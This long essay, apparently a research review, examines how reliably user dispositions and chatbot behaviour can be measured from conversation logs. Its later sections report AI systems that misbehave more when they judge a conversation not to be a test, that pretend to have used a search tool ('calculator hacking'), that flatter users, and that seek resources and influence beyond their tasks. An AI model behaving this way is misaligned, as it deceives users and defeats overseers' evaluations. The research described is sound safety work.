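Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* with Chameleon, a dataset of Reddit posts. They found 1,667 people who had written in at least three Reddit communities and sampled three posts per person, each from a different community. The 5,001 posts have a median length of 186 words and come from 645 communities, including ones for relationship advice, personal finance and people with suicidal thoughts.

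The researchers inferred these people's scores from their posts, without having them fill in questionnaires. The scores covered 26 dimensions: the Big Five, ten values such as security and achievement, five aspects of motivation, and six attitudes to risk. Two methods extracted features from each post. SEANCE counts words that appear in dictionaries of emotional, cognitive and social terms, while LangExtract uses GPT-4o to pick out revealing phrases and explain what they suggest about the writer. GPT-4o then read each set of features and answered the questionnaires as if it were the post's author. The researchers standardized the two methods' scores and averaged them.

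The mean intraclass correlation (ICC) of the combined scores was .27, and the ICCs for all 26 dimensions were between .25 and .30. Harry and colleagues conclude that 72–74% of the variance reflects temporary states, and that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences between them do.

The data can't support this conclusion, because the 73% of variance not explained by stable differences between people also includes measurement error. The researchers call this share "occasion specificity", but in latent state-trait theory that term excludes error. If someone sounds anxious in a post about money, she may always be anxious about money, she may have had a bad week, or GPT-4o may have misjudged her. The researchers can't separate these possibilities because they had only one post per person in each community.

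### Stable differences or noise

Even the .27 is too high. Suppose every score were pure noise with a variance of 1. The average of three such scores has a variance of one third, so people's averages would still differ. If an investigator counts all of that variance as stable differences between people, the result is

apparent ICC = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = .25

Harry and colleagues acknowledge that the variance of their averages includes sampling error and that their figure for stable differences is probably an upper bound. They present their conclusion as conservative for this reason. But their method gives .25 for pure noise and .27 for the real posts, so it has found very little evidence of stable differences.

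In a later paper, Harry and Feng correct for this bias. For the Big Five, the average ICC falls to .013. It ranges from .022 for conscientiousness to −.007 for neuroticism (estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is close to it). For all 26 dimensions, we can work backwards from the original mean. If the true ICC is ρ, three posts per person give

apparent ICC = (1 + 2ρ) / (4 − ρ)

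An apparent ICC of .273 then corresponds to a true one of about .04.

This correction doesn't show that the other 96–99% of the variance reflects states. Separating states from error requires two measures of the same post. Chameleon has them, but on individual scales the two methods' scores correlated at only .06 on average. If the methods are equally reliable and their errors are independent, only about 6% of the variance in a score reflects something that both detect in the post, whether lasting or momentary. One method could be much better than the other, since reliabilities of .36 and .01 would produce the same correlation, but the data don't show which one to trust.

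Harry and colleagues attribute the disagreement to calibration, but differences in average level and spread don't lower a correlation. If one method scored every post two points higher than the other, the two would still correlate perfectly. Harry and colleagues also note that the methods agree much better on a post's whole profile of 26 scores, with a mean correlation of .71. But their formula uses the scores before standardization, so even profiles of different people will look alike if GPT-4o generally gives higher scores for kindness than for gambling. Scoring Ana and Ben relative to other users avoided this problem.

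The researchers give three reasons for thinking that the variation within people is more than noise. One is that the ICCs are similar across the 26 dimensions, when noise would make them vary more. In fact noise would also make them similar. With this many people, nearly all of 26 pure-noise scales would have an apparent ICC between .23 and .27. The real coefficients are slightly higher and slightly more spread out, which suggests that a few dimensions contain some stable differences. The highest, for concern about fairness and the welfare of others, corresponds to a true ICC of about .09.

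Another reason is that both methods give nearly the same ICC. Two unrelated sources of noise would also give similar ICCs, because each would give .25. Both methods also use GPT-4o to fill in the questionnaires.

The third reason is better. Posts in communities about suicide and depression scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general community, and posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement. Both methods found these differences, so the scores contain some information. But the differences are between averages over dozens of posts or more, which can be informative even when each score is mostly noise. The differences may also reflect subject matter, because a post about a pension will mention security whatever its author is like. Subtracting each community's average from its posts' scores moved the mean ICC only from .273 to .266. It would have raised the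 ICC noticeably if differences between communities made up much of the variation within people.

Harry and colleagues also sorted the posts into six psychological types, and found that 94.7% of people appeared as at least two types in their three posts. This is weak evidence of changing states, because 97.2% of people would appear as at least two types if each post were assigned at random to one of six equally common types.

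### How many posts an estimate would need

The ICC determines how much writing an investigator has to collect. The table applies the Spearman-Brown formula to the three figures, assuming every post comes from a different context.

| ICC of a single post | Where the figure comes from | Posts for a reliability of .80 | Posts for a reliability of .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .27 | Chameleon as published | 11 | 25 |
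| .04 | The same mean, corrected for bias | 96 | 216 |
| .013 | Harry and Feng's corrected mean for the Big Five | 304 | 684 |

If the published figure were right, a couple of weeks of regular posting would be enough to compare people's dispositions. With the corrected figures, it would take months or years. The longer estimates are very imprecise because the 95% interval for a single trait's ICC is about ±.03. For some traits the true ICC could be zero, in which case no number of posts would be enough.

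People may still have stable dispositions. When they report their own behaviour several times a day, differences between people account for a much larger share of the variance than they do in scored posts. A better way of scoring posts might raise the ICC, so that a shorter record would be enough.

A reliable average score could reflect either anxiety or a habit of using emotional words. To find out which, an investigator has to compare the scores with other evidence about the same people.

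### Inferring personality from chats

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared participants' ratings of their own Big Five traits with ChatGPT's estimates, which were based on the participants' conversations with a chatbot. When the chatbot was instructed to find out about the traits, the estimates correlated with the self-ratings at .44 on average. In two sets of unconstrained conversations, the average correlations were .19 and .11.

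The instructions probably helped because they changed the situation. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet has little opportunity to show how sociable she is unless the chatbot asks about something like her weekend. An investigator who can ask questions may therefore learn as much from one well-chosen conversation as from many ordinary ones, but an operator with only a log of past requests can't do this.

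Aggregation might make up some of the difference. If one conversation correlates at r with a questionnaire, the average of k conversations should correlate at

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Suppose an ordinary conversation correlates at .11 with self-rated extraversion and has an ICC of .10. Ten conversations would raise the correlation to .25 and a hundred would raise it to .33, but it could never exceed .35. If the ICC were .27, the limit would be .21. It would be lower because a higher ICC with the same weak correlation means that the conversations reliably measure something other than extraversion.

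For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 participants, about 93 each. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that a model trained on their chats inferred traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability with up to 60% accuracy.

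The significance of 60% accuracy depends on how many answers the model could choose from. If it had to say whether each person was in the top or bottom half on a trait, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 60% would correspond to a correlation of about .31. With three equal groups, guessing would be right only a third of the time, so 60% would be much more impressive. "Up to" also means that 60% is the best result, which is usually partly luck when there are several. Even at 60%, the model would be wrong about two people in five, which is too many for decisions about individuals.

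More personal material doesn't guarantee accurate inferences either. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models 555 interviews in which people described recent emotional and social experiences. In the same session, the interviewees had also completed a personality questionnaire with only ten questions for five traits. Zhu and colleagues conclude that current models have limited ability to infer personality from natural language, and advise caution in clinical use. The questionnaire's brevity may explain part of any disagreement between its scores and the models' inferences.

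*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) infers personality profiles from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, to study simulated users. It reports only statistics for the whole population and warns against treating an inferred profile as a reliable assessment of any one user.

### Testing whether longer histories help

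Testing whether more conversations improve trait estimates requires measuring accuracy at several history lengths. An investigator could infer each user's traits from one randomly chosen conversation, then from five, twenty and eighty, and correlate each set of estimates with the users' questionnaire scores. If the correlation rises along the predicted curve, the longer history is adding information about the disposition. If it levels off early at a low value, either the conversations don't express the trait or the model infers it incorrectly. The investigator should also compare eighty conversations about one subject with eighty about many, because conversations about one subject may only show how the user behaves when discussing it.

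*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) examines whether longer conversations expose more of a user's personal profile, using synthetic conversations in which language models play the parts. A longer conversation adds turns from the same occasion, so it isn't a substitute for more conversations.

Simulated users also make the problem look easier than it is. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play each of Chameleon's 1,667 people in the communities where that person had posted. When the model received one fixed description of each person, differences between people accounted for 91% of the variance in its Big Five ratings (an ICC of .91), compared with about 1% in the real posts. A single observation of a simulated person would therefore be more reliable than 684 real posts. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the simulated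 people gave direct ratings while the real scores came from noisy analysis of text. Even so, an inference method that works on simulated users could fail completely on real ones.

### How an assistant builds a memory

An assistant that remembers its users has to condense their past conversations into something short enough to consult each time. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, trained a small model to do this. They divide a user's history into chunks, each of which might correspond to several days or weeks of use. The model reads the first chunk and writes a memory in ordinary language. It then reads the next chunk together with that memory and writes a new version, and so on. In their notation,

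Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

where Cᵢ is the current chunk, Mᵢ₋₁ is the previous memory and f is the language model. The memory can't exceed 2,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). When the user asks something new, the model sees only the final memory and the question.

The training rewards the model when its final answer suits the user, so the model has to learn to predict which details will be useful before it receives the question. The dataset makes this difficult by revealing most preferences indirectly. For example, a user may ask for help wording an email that happens to mention what he likes to eat. Preferences can also change, as when a user who asked for vegetarian recipes takes up fitness training and wants high-protein meals.

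With the memory, the trained model chose or wrote a suitable answer 55% of the time. OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5, did so 37–48% of the time when given the conversation history. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on the multiple-choice questions, which have four options. The users were all simulated and GPT-5 wrote the conversations, so results with real users could be quite different.

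All the models did worse on preferences that go against the stereotype of the user's group and on preferences that had changed. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as reliance on assumptions about the population. Such reliance resembles shrinkage, except that shrinkage weakens as evidence accumulates. A model that ignores a user's stated dislike of something because most people in her group like it gives the group far too much weight.

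### Facts, preferences and dispositions

PersonaMem-v2 mostly tests whether a model can find and apply facts and preferences. The correct answer to each question depends on a preference that appears in some passage of the history, so one passage can be enough to answer it. This is reasonable for facts, since a second mention of a user's dog adds little to the first. Some preferences are also dispositions in the broad sense, because they last and people differ in them. But a tendency such as curtness or caution appears only as a difference in how often people act that way, and a memory written in sentences is badly suited to recording frequencies.

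Suppose most users are curt in 20% of their conversations and one user is curt in 30%. After 100 conversations, she should have about 30 curt ones instead of 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But no single curt conversation is unusual, since everyone has some. A model that builds a memory of her by reading the history in chunks and keeping only what seems notable may discard them all, and later versions of the memory can't recover what an earlier version left out. Conversely, if she loses her temper once, the model may record that she is short-tempered without noting that this happened in only one of the 100 conversations.

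A running average avoids both mistakes while using hardly any space. The system needs only the current average and the number of conversations behind it:

new average = old average + (new score − old average) / number of conversations

It could keep separate averages for a few kinds of situation, which would preserve an if-then profile. It could also store the date of the latest observation so that old evidence can count for less.

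*Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds descriptions of users from their searches, clicks and purchases instead of their chats. A language model summarizes each day's actions as a list of intentions. A second model groups similar intentions from several weeks and describes each group, so one user can have several descriptions, each with a list of the evidence for it. Training rewards the second model for forming coherent groups and making only claims that the evidence supports, and discourages it from leaving out too much or basing a description on very little evidence.

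The lists of evidence let readers count how many days support a description, which a free-text memory usually doesn't allow. Choi and colleagues also found that better descriptions predicted more accurately what users would click, buy or search for in the following week. However, their measures of quality don't test whether a description distinguishes one user from another. The description "follows the news" may be well supported for a particular user and equally true of most others. To estimate a disposition, the system would also have to compare each user with the rest.

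### Whether models notice the user's state

A profile of a user's lasting tendencies can still be a poor guide to the current conversation. Harry and colleagues give the example of a student, John, who writes one email in a panic because he is stuck and another because he is excited about two possible directions for his work. A good teacher would begin the first reply by reassuring him and the second by discussing his ideas.

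The researchers claim that language models are "state-blind", meaning that they respond the same way whatever the user's state. They asked GPT-4o and two smaller open models 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend. Each model answered every question once without a profile and once with a profile for each of the six psychological types, including one anxious and unsure and another driven and assertive. The answers' average similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, was .77 for Llama 3.1 8B, .82 for GPT-4o and .85 for Qwen 2.5 14B.

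Adding any profile changed the answers, but the type of profile seemed to matter little. The average distance from the answer without a profile ranged only from .19 to .22 across the six types. Harry and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the presence of a profile but don't distinguish between profiles.

The experiment doesn't establish this. Each model had to answer as the person described, not help that person, so the results are weak evidence of how an assistant would treat an anxious user. The profiles also listed general personality scores and values, much like trait descriptions, and didn't include the person's current mood. Equal distances don't mean equal answers either, since six towns can all be ten miles from a city and far from each other. The direct comparisons between types are more relevant, but they give at most modest support for the claim. The most similar pairs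 scored about .83, compared with about .79 for the most similar of the three reported comparisons with no profile. Two answers to the same question will always share a subject, and this measure may miss a difference in tone that would matter a great deal to the reader.

In a later study by Harry and Feng, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly responded to a person's state when the prompt described it in plain words, although here too it was playing the person instead of helping them. The model played people looking at advertisements for a clinical trial. By chance, 479 of these simulated people answered at least once when the prompt described them as wary of medical institutions and at least once when it described a different concern. On five-point scales, the wary answers were 1.8 points lower for the advertisement's appeal and 2.4 points lower for willingness to recommend the trial.

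Harry and colleagues also tested reward models, which score replies during training so that a language model learns to produce better ones. They had three reward models score the same replies with different user profiles. For the distressed user, one model's scores were 0.76 standard deviations higher than with no profile, and another's were 1.12 lower. The second model's scores fell by about as much for every other type of user, so most of the difference between the two models is in whether adding any profile raises or lowers the score.

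The researchers say that a reply should get the same score whoever the user is, which conflicts with their view that good replies adapt to the user. If John needs reassurance when he is panicking but not when he is confident, the same reply can't be equally good in both states. A better test would have people in each state rate several replies, then check whether the reward model gives the highest scores to the replies they found most helpful.

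### Using the trait and the state together

To judge how a user is feeling now, a system can combine the latest message with the user's usual level:

estimated current level = usual level + [Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))] × (reading − usual level)

Here Var(s) is how much the user varies from one conversation to another, and Var(e) is the variance of the error in reading one message. Suppose Hana and Ivan both have a usual curtness of 3 out of 10, and each sends a message that a judge model rates at 8. The variance of the judge's error is 4. Hana's curtness has a variance of 4, so her estimated curtness in that conversation is 3 + .5 × 5 = 5.5. Ivan's has a variance of 1, so his estimate is 3 + .2 × 5 = 4. The same message is better evidence of a real change in Hana than in Ivan, which is a practical reason to store a user's spread as well as their average, as Fleeson's view suggests.

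If Hana's next message also gets an 8 and the judge's errors are independent, the error variance halves and the estimate for her rises to 6.3. The system can then change how it responds, perhaps by giving shorter answers or correcting its mistake first.

The assistant's long-term record of Hana's irritability should change much less than its estimate of her current state. If her average of 3 comes from 20 earlier conversations, even a whole conversation at 8 raises it only to 3.2. An assistant that noted "Hana is irritable" would be treating one bad day as a disposition, and might handle her too carefully for months. The assistant should let the estimate of her current state expire and keep only the small change to the average, recorded under the situation that provoked her.

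A general description of a person may not predict how they react to particular situations. Harry and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions, a simulation built on a fixed description of a person can't reproduce how that person's reactions to situations differ from those of similar people, however detailed the description. One assumption is that the description contains no information about those differences. A memory built from the person's behaviour in many situations could contain that information, as long as the system also records the situations.

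Harry and Feng also built an alternative that holds several possible states for each person and selects one to suit the situation. Its between-person share of variance for extraversion was .023, close to the .019 in the real posts, but for three of the other four traits the share was still .49 or more. The alternative was no better than fixed descriptions at capturing how particular individuals departed from their type. Its correlation with those departures was .004, compared with .026 for fixed descriptions, and the test couldn't reliably detect correlations below about .04. In the study of advertisements, the model behaved very differently when given a state to express. Choosing the right state for a particular person was the difficult part, and an assistant would face the same difficulty with a user who has sent only a few messages.

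## Errors that more observations do not remove

A longer record reduces the effect of passing moods, odd replies and random coding mistakes. It doesn't help when the whole record is wrong in the same direction. The standard formula shows why:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value over many repetitions of a study. The bias is the distance between the true value and the value that the estimate approaches as the record grows. Only the variance shrinks as the number of independent observations, n, increases.

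Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 20% of conversations. A judge model flags all of these, but also wrongly flags 10% of the other conversations. It will flag about 20% + 10% × 80% = 28% of conversations.

| Conversations judged | Typical 95% interval | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% to 37% | 9.2 points |
| 1,000 | 25% to 31% | 8.1 points |
| 10,000 | 27% to 29% | 8.0 points |

The interval from 100 conversations just reaches the true value, while the much narrower interval from 10,000 excludes it. Beyond about 32 conversations, bias contributes more to the mean squared error than chance does.

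A constant bias does less damage to comparisons. If a second chatbot flatters users in 40% of conversations, the same judge will report 46%, so it ranks the two chatbots correctly and only slightly understates the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this to measure how a model changes after further training, arguing that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after. They may differ if the training affects something the judge is biased about. For example, if an update makes replies warmer but no more flattering, a judge that mistakes warmth for flattery will report an increase in flattery.

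### Judges that make the same mistakes

Investigators often use several judge models and treat their agreement as evidence that they are right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges and found an average correlation of .21 between the errors of any two. The design effect, which earlier gave the value of correlated turns, applies here too:

equivalent independent judges = 10 / (1 + 9 × .21) = 3.5

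An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system appeared significantly better only when the researchers ignored the shared errors.

Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the measured bias towards padded answers fell from .55 for a small Qwen3 model to about .13 for a MiniMax model. But MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Combining judges from different model families did not make their errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge did better than the whole panel, because the other judges tended to make the same mistakes and could outvote it.

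*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with people. A shared bias could explain this, and may also explain why Contreras's questionnaire matched judge models better than it matched people on responsiveness. But the human labels could be part of the problem, because human raters sometimes disagree or follow unwritten conventions. The data on the two kinds of judge can't separate these explanations.

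Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples. In the flattery example, people could label 100 conversations as free of flattery and count how many the judge wrongly flags. If it flags 10, the investigator can correct the judge's overall figure:

corrected rate = (.28 − .10) / (1 − .10) = .20

This version of the correction assumes that the judge never misses flattery. The 10% is also estimated from only 100 conversations, so the corrected rate has a 95% interval of about 15% to 25% no matter how many conversations the judge reads. At that point, more human labels would be much more useful than more conversations.

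### Situations missing from the record

Suppose Julia uses a chatbot only to fix faulty code, and is curt in 40% of those conversations. If a tenth of all her conversations, including those with people, are about faulty code and she is curt in 5% of the rest, her overall rate is 8.5%. Observing another thousand of her chats about code would make the 40% estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to her overall rate.

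If Julia also asked the chatbot about recipes and travel, an investigator could estimate her rate for each subject and weight it by how often that subject comes up in her life. Weighting cannot make up for situations that never appear in the record, so the investigator would then have to find other evidence, such as friends' ratings, or limit the claim to how Julia treats a chatbot when her code fails.

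Tests of models are often unrepresentative of actual use, because developers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more representative method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the model's release, they compared these rates with the rates in actual use.

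For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare it with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted the rates no better overall than assuming they would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web search tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

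Even these conversations were a selection, because the researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Outside investigators have to rely on public collections, which are even less representative. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the method with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically within a factor of about three of the actual rates, but the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with agent work, such as lying about tools, than for other kinds.

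A product's settings are part of the situation too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and tested ChatGPT both in its chat interface and through the API, the connection that software uses. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less. With only 14 conversations per condition, the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but an investigator can't assume that API tests always err in the same direction.

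Kaplan found a larger effect from a single setting, whether the model reasons before answering. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would seek more resources or influence than its tasks needed. With reasoning switched on, it gave acceptable answers 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference that could easily be chance. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. Asking more questions with reasoning on would not have revealed this, so Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning on and off.

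### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 1.0% of tests and 4.8% of real conversations. Running more tests would give a more precise estimate of the 1.0% rate, but would not move that estimate closer to 4.8%.

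The recognition rates in this example are realistic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions.

These figures measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it does so while working. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 1.2–26.8% of runs on two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. These rates are only a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because a model may recognise one without writing that it has, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

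The effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour is harder to establish. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found that only five of 25 models showed a difference above 1% in how often they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they did not. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

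Other evidence suggests that recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. The study of specification gaming describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more in scenarios designed to tempt it, although the intervention might also have had other effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

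Investigators can at least measure how easily models recognise their tests as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides software for doing this with existing benchmarks. More realistic tests also help. In the simulated conversations at OpenAI, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Kaplan had judges rate how much each of his questions looked like a test, and found that training had changed answers to the most test-like questions at least as much as answers to the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but all his questions were recognisably tests, so the comparison can't show how the models behave in ordinary use.

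### Averages across a change

If a user is curt in 10% of conversations until June and 40% afterwards, an average of 25% describes neither period. Models can change just as abruptly. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the same API connection twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

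Time-weighting makes recent conversations count for more. It is a running average with a fixed weight, w, in place of 1 divided by the number of conversations:

new average = old average + w × (new score − old average)

In an exponentially weighted average that gives the latest conversation a weight of w = .1, each conversation counts 10% less than the one after it. If the user's behaviour changes suddenly, the average moves about 88% of the way to the new level within 20 conversations. But however long the record gets, the average is only as precise as an ordinary average of (2 − w)/w = 19 conversations. A smaller w makes the average more precise but slower to respond to change.

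In a change-point check, the investigator looks for the date when behaviour changed by dividing the record at every possible date and finding the one with the largest difference between the averages before and after it, relative to the standard error. Some date will have the largest difference even if nothing changed. To allow for this, the investigator shuffles the order of the conversations many times, repeats the search each time, and counts how often a shuffled record produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

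Small records rarely give a firm answer about whether behaviour has changed. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a conventional significance test has an 80% chance of detecting. By this standard, an investigator would need about 30 conversations on each side of a known date to detect a rise in curtness from 10% to 40%, and more if the date is unknown.

With models, investigators can ask the same questions at regular intervals and record which version answered. They should also sample an unchanged model twice to measure how much the results differ by chance. When Kaplan did this with 40 combinations of models and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the questions about resources and influence. When he found no drift, he reported how large a change the data could have missed.

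### Rare but serious acts

An average hides rare but dangerous acts, and a small sample may not contain any. If the true probability of such an act is p, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 independent conversations is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. If the sample contains no cases, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 0.3%, and a company with a million conversations could still have 3,000 cases. Sheahan and Carroll make the same calculation for 100,000 samples and get about 0.003%, or 30 cases in a million.

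In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each prompt in a small test produces the dangerous behaviour, even when p was far too low for the behaviour to appear in a few replies. They then used the ten highest values of p to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of prompts. Their method assumes that, for the riskiest prompts, −log(−log p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

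Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour once in a million replies (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 460 replies, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

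In one study that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but not to show that a model is safe. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, but attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

Later work estimates small probabilities more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then weights each reply to correct for the alteration. A reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as one thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 replies, on average, to find one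 harmful reply that rare.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. If a tenth of prompts produce unusually long replies, a tenth of those produce still longer ones, and so on for four steps, the longest replies have a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals. But the researchers studied only overlong and repetitive replies, and their estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. They warn against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

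### When users and models influence each other

A user may be curt because a chatbot made mistakes, and the chatbot then responds to the curt message. Ward and colleagues found that models can mirror their own earlier behaviour, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. A user who happens to provoke one untruthful answer may get more of them, and the model will then seem less truthful with that user than with others.

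If each user has used only one chatbot, no number of conversations can separate the user's influence on the behaviour from the chatbot's. Suppose Karim uses chatbot A and has an average curtness of 6 out of 10, while Lena uses chatbot B and averages 3. The difference could come from the users, the chatbots or both. An investigator could find out whether Karim is curter by having both people use both chatbots.

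| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Karim | 6 | 4 |
| Lena | 5 | 3 |

When both use the same chatbot, Karim is only one point curter than Lena. The other two points of the original difference came from chatbot A, which makes both of them curter. If Lena had scored 3 with both chatbots, the result would be an if-then profile with the chatbot as the situation, because A would make Karim curter but not Lena.

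In a larger study, the investigator could fit the model

score = overall mean + effect of the user + effect of the chatbot + effect of this pairing + remainder

Each pairing of a user with a chatbot needs at least two conversations, as does each pairing of a user with a kind of situation. The investigator should assign the chatbots and their order at random, because people who choose their own may pick one that suits their temperament or switch after a bad experience. Ordinary logs can help if enough people have used several chatbots for similar tasks. Zhao and colleagues faced a similar problem with models and harnesses, and discarded every harness that had been used with only one model.

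Crossing users with chatbots separates their lasting effects, but it doesn't show how they affect each other from one message to the next. To study that, an investigator could randomly vary a single reply, such as by including or omitting an apology after a mistake, and compare what users write next. The simulation at OpenAI instead keeps the conversation so far fixed and changes the model that replies. Because it generates only one reply, it can't capture how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their predictions. This suggests that mutual adaptation has little effect on overall rates of misbehaviour, but it could still matter a lot in a few long conversations.

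## Whether operators should build long-run profiles of users

A chatbot's operator can pool months of conversations into a profile, a stored set of estimates about one user's dispositions, such as curtness, and personal details, such as age. Whether a profile is worth having depends on what the operator does with it and what happens to the user when it is wrong.

### The arguments on each side

Without profiles, an operator still has to make assumptions about its users, and usually treats them all as average. A profile replaces some of these assumptions with evidence. For example, an assistant is less likely to treat a blunt message as anger if the user's profile shows that they are usually blunt.

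Some problems also become visible only over time. One sad message may reflect a bad evening, but two months of messages sadder than the user's average may be a sign of depression. Someone planning a fraud can split the work into dozens of conversations, none of which looks suspicious alone. And if an operator can't estimate age from behaviour, it has to trust whatever date of birth a child types or demand identification from every adult.

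One argument against long-run profiles is that users can choose what to tell a chatbot but can't easily foresee what someone could infer from all of it together. A user might mention a clinic, a new diet and a cancelled trip in three different months without meaning to reveal a pregnancy. Once the operator has stored that inference, a data breach could expose it or a court could order the operator to hand it over.

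A wrong guess in one conversation usually does no harm after the conversation ends, but a wrong entry in a profile can affect every later reply without the user ever seeing the entry. If an assistant answers stiffly because the profile describes the user as hostile, the user may become curt, which seems to confirm the profile. Shrinkage towards a group mean also adds errors for people unlike their group.

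Even a perfectly accurate profile could lead a chatbot to treat a user badly. Suppose a man spent years asking a chatbot about overdoses because his brother was addicted to painkillers, and now asks how much paracetamol to give a child with a fever. The right answer depends on the child's weight, and making the reply warier because of his history would help nobody. Someone who used to misuse a chatbot and has stopped could also be treated badly because of an old record they can't change.

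The benefits mostly come from narrow profiles. An operator that wants to notice lasting distress needs a record of mood, but not estimates of the user's religion or income. The objections are strongest against a general profile kept in case it becomes useful.

### What redacted logs still reveal

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a language model can infer about users once their explicit descriptions of themselves are removed. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, removed messages such as "I am a single mom of two". The same model then read the remaining messages and guessed each person's details.

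The table gives weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reflect both how many members of each group the model finds and how often its labels are right.

| | Language model | Simpler statistical model | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | .86 | .52 | .26 |
| Gender | .76 | .64 | .52 |
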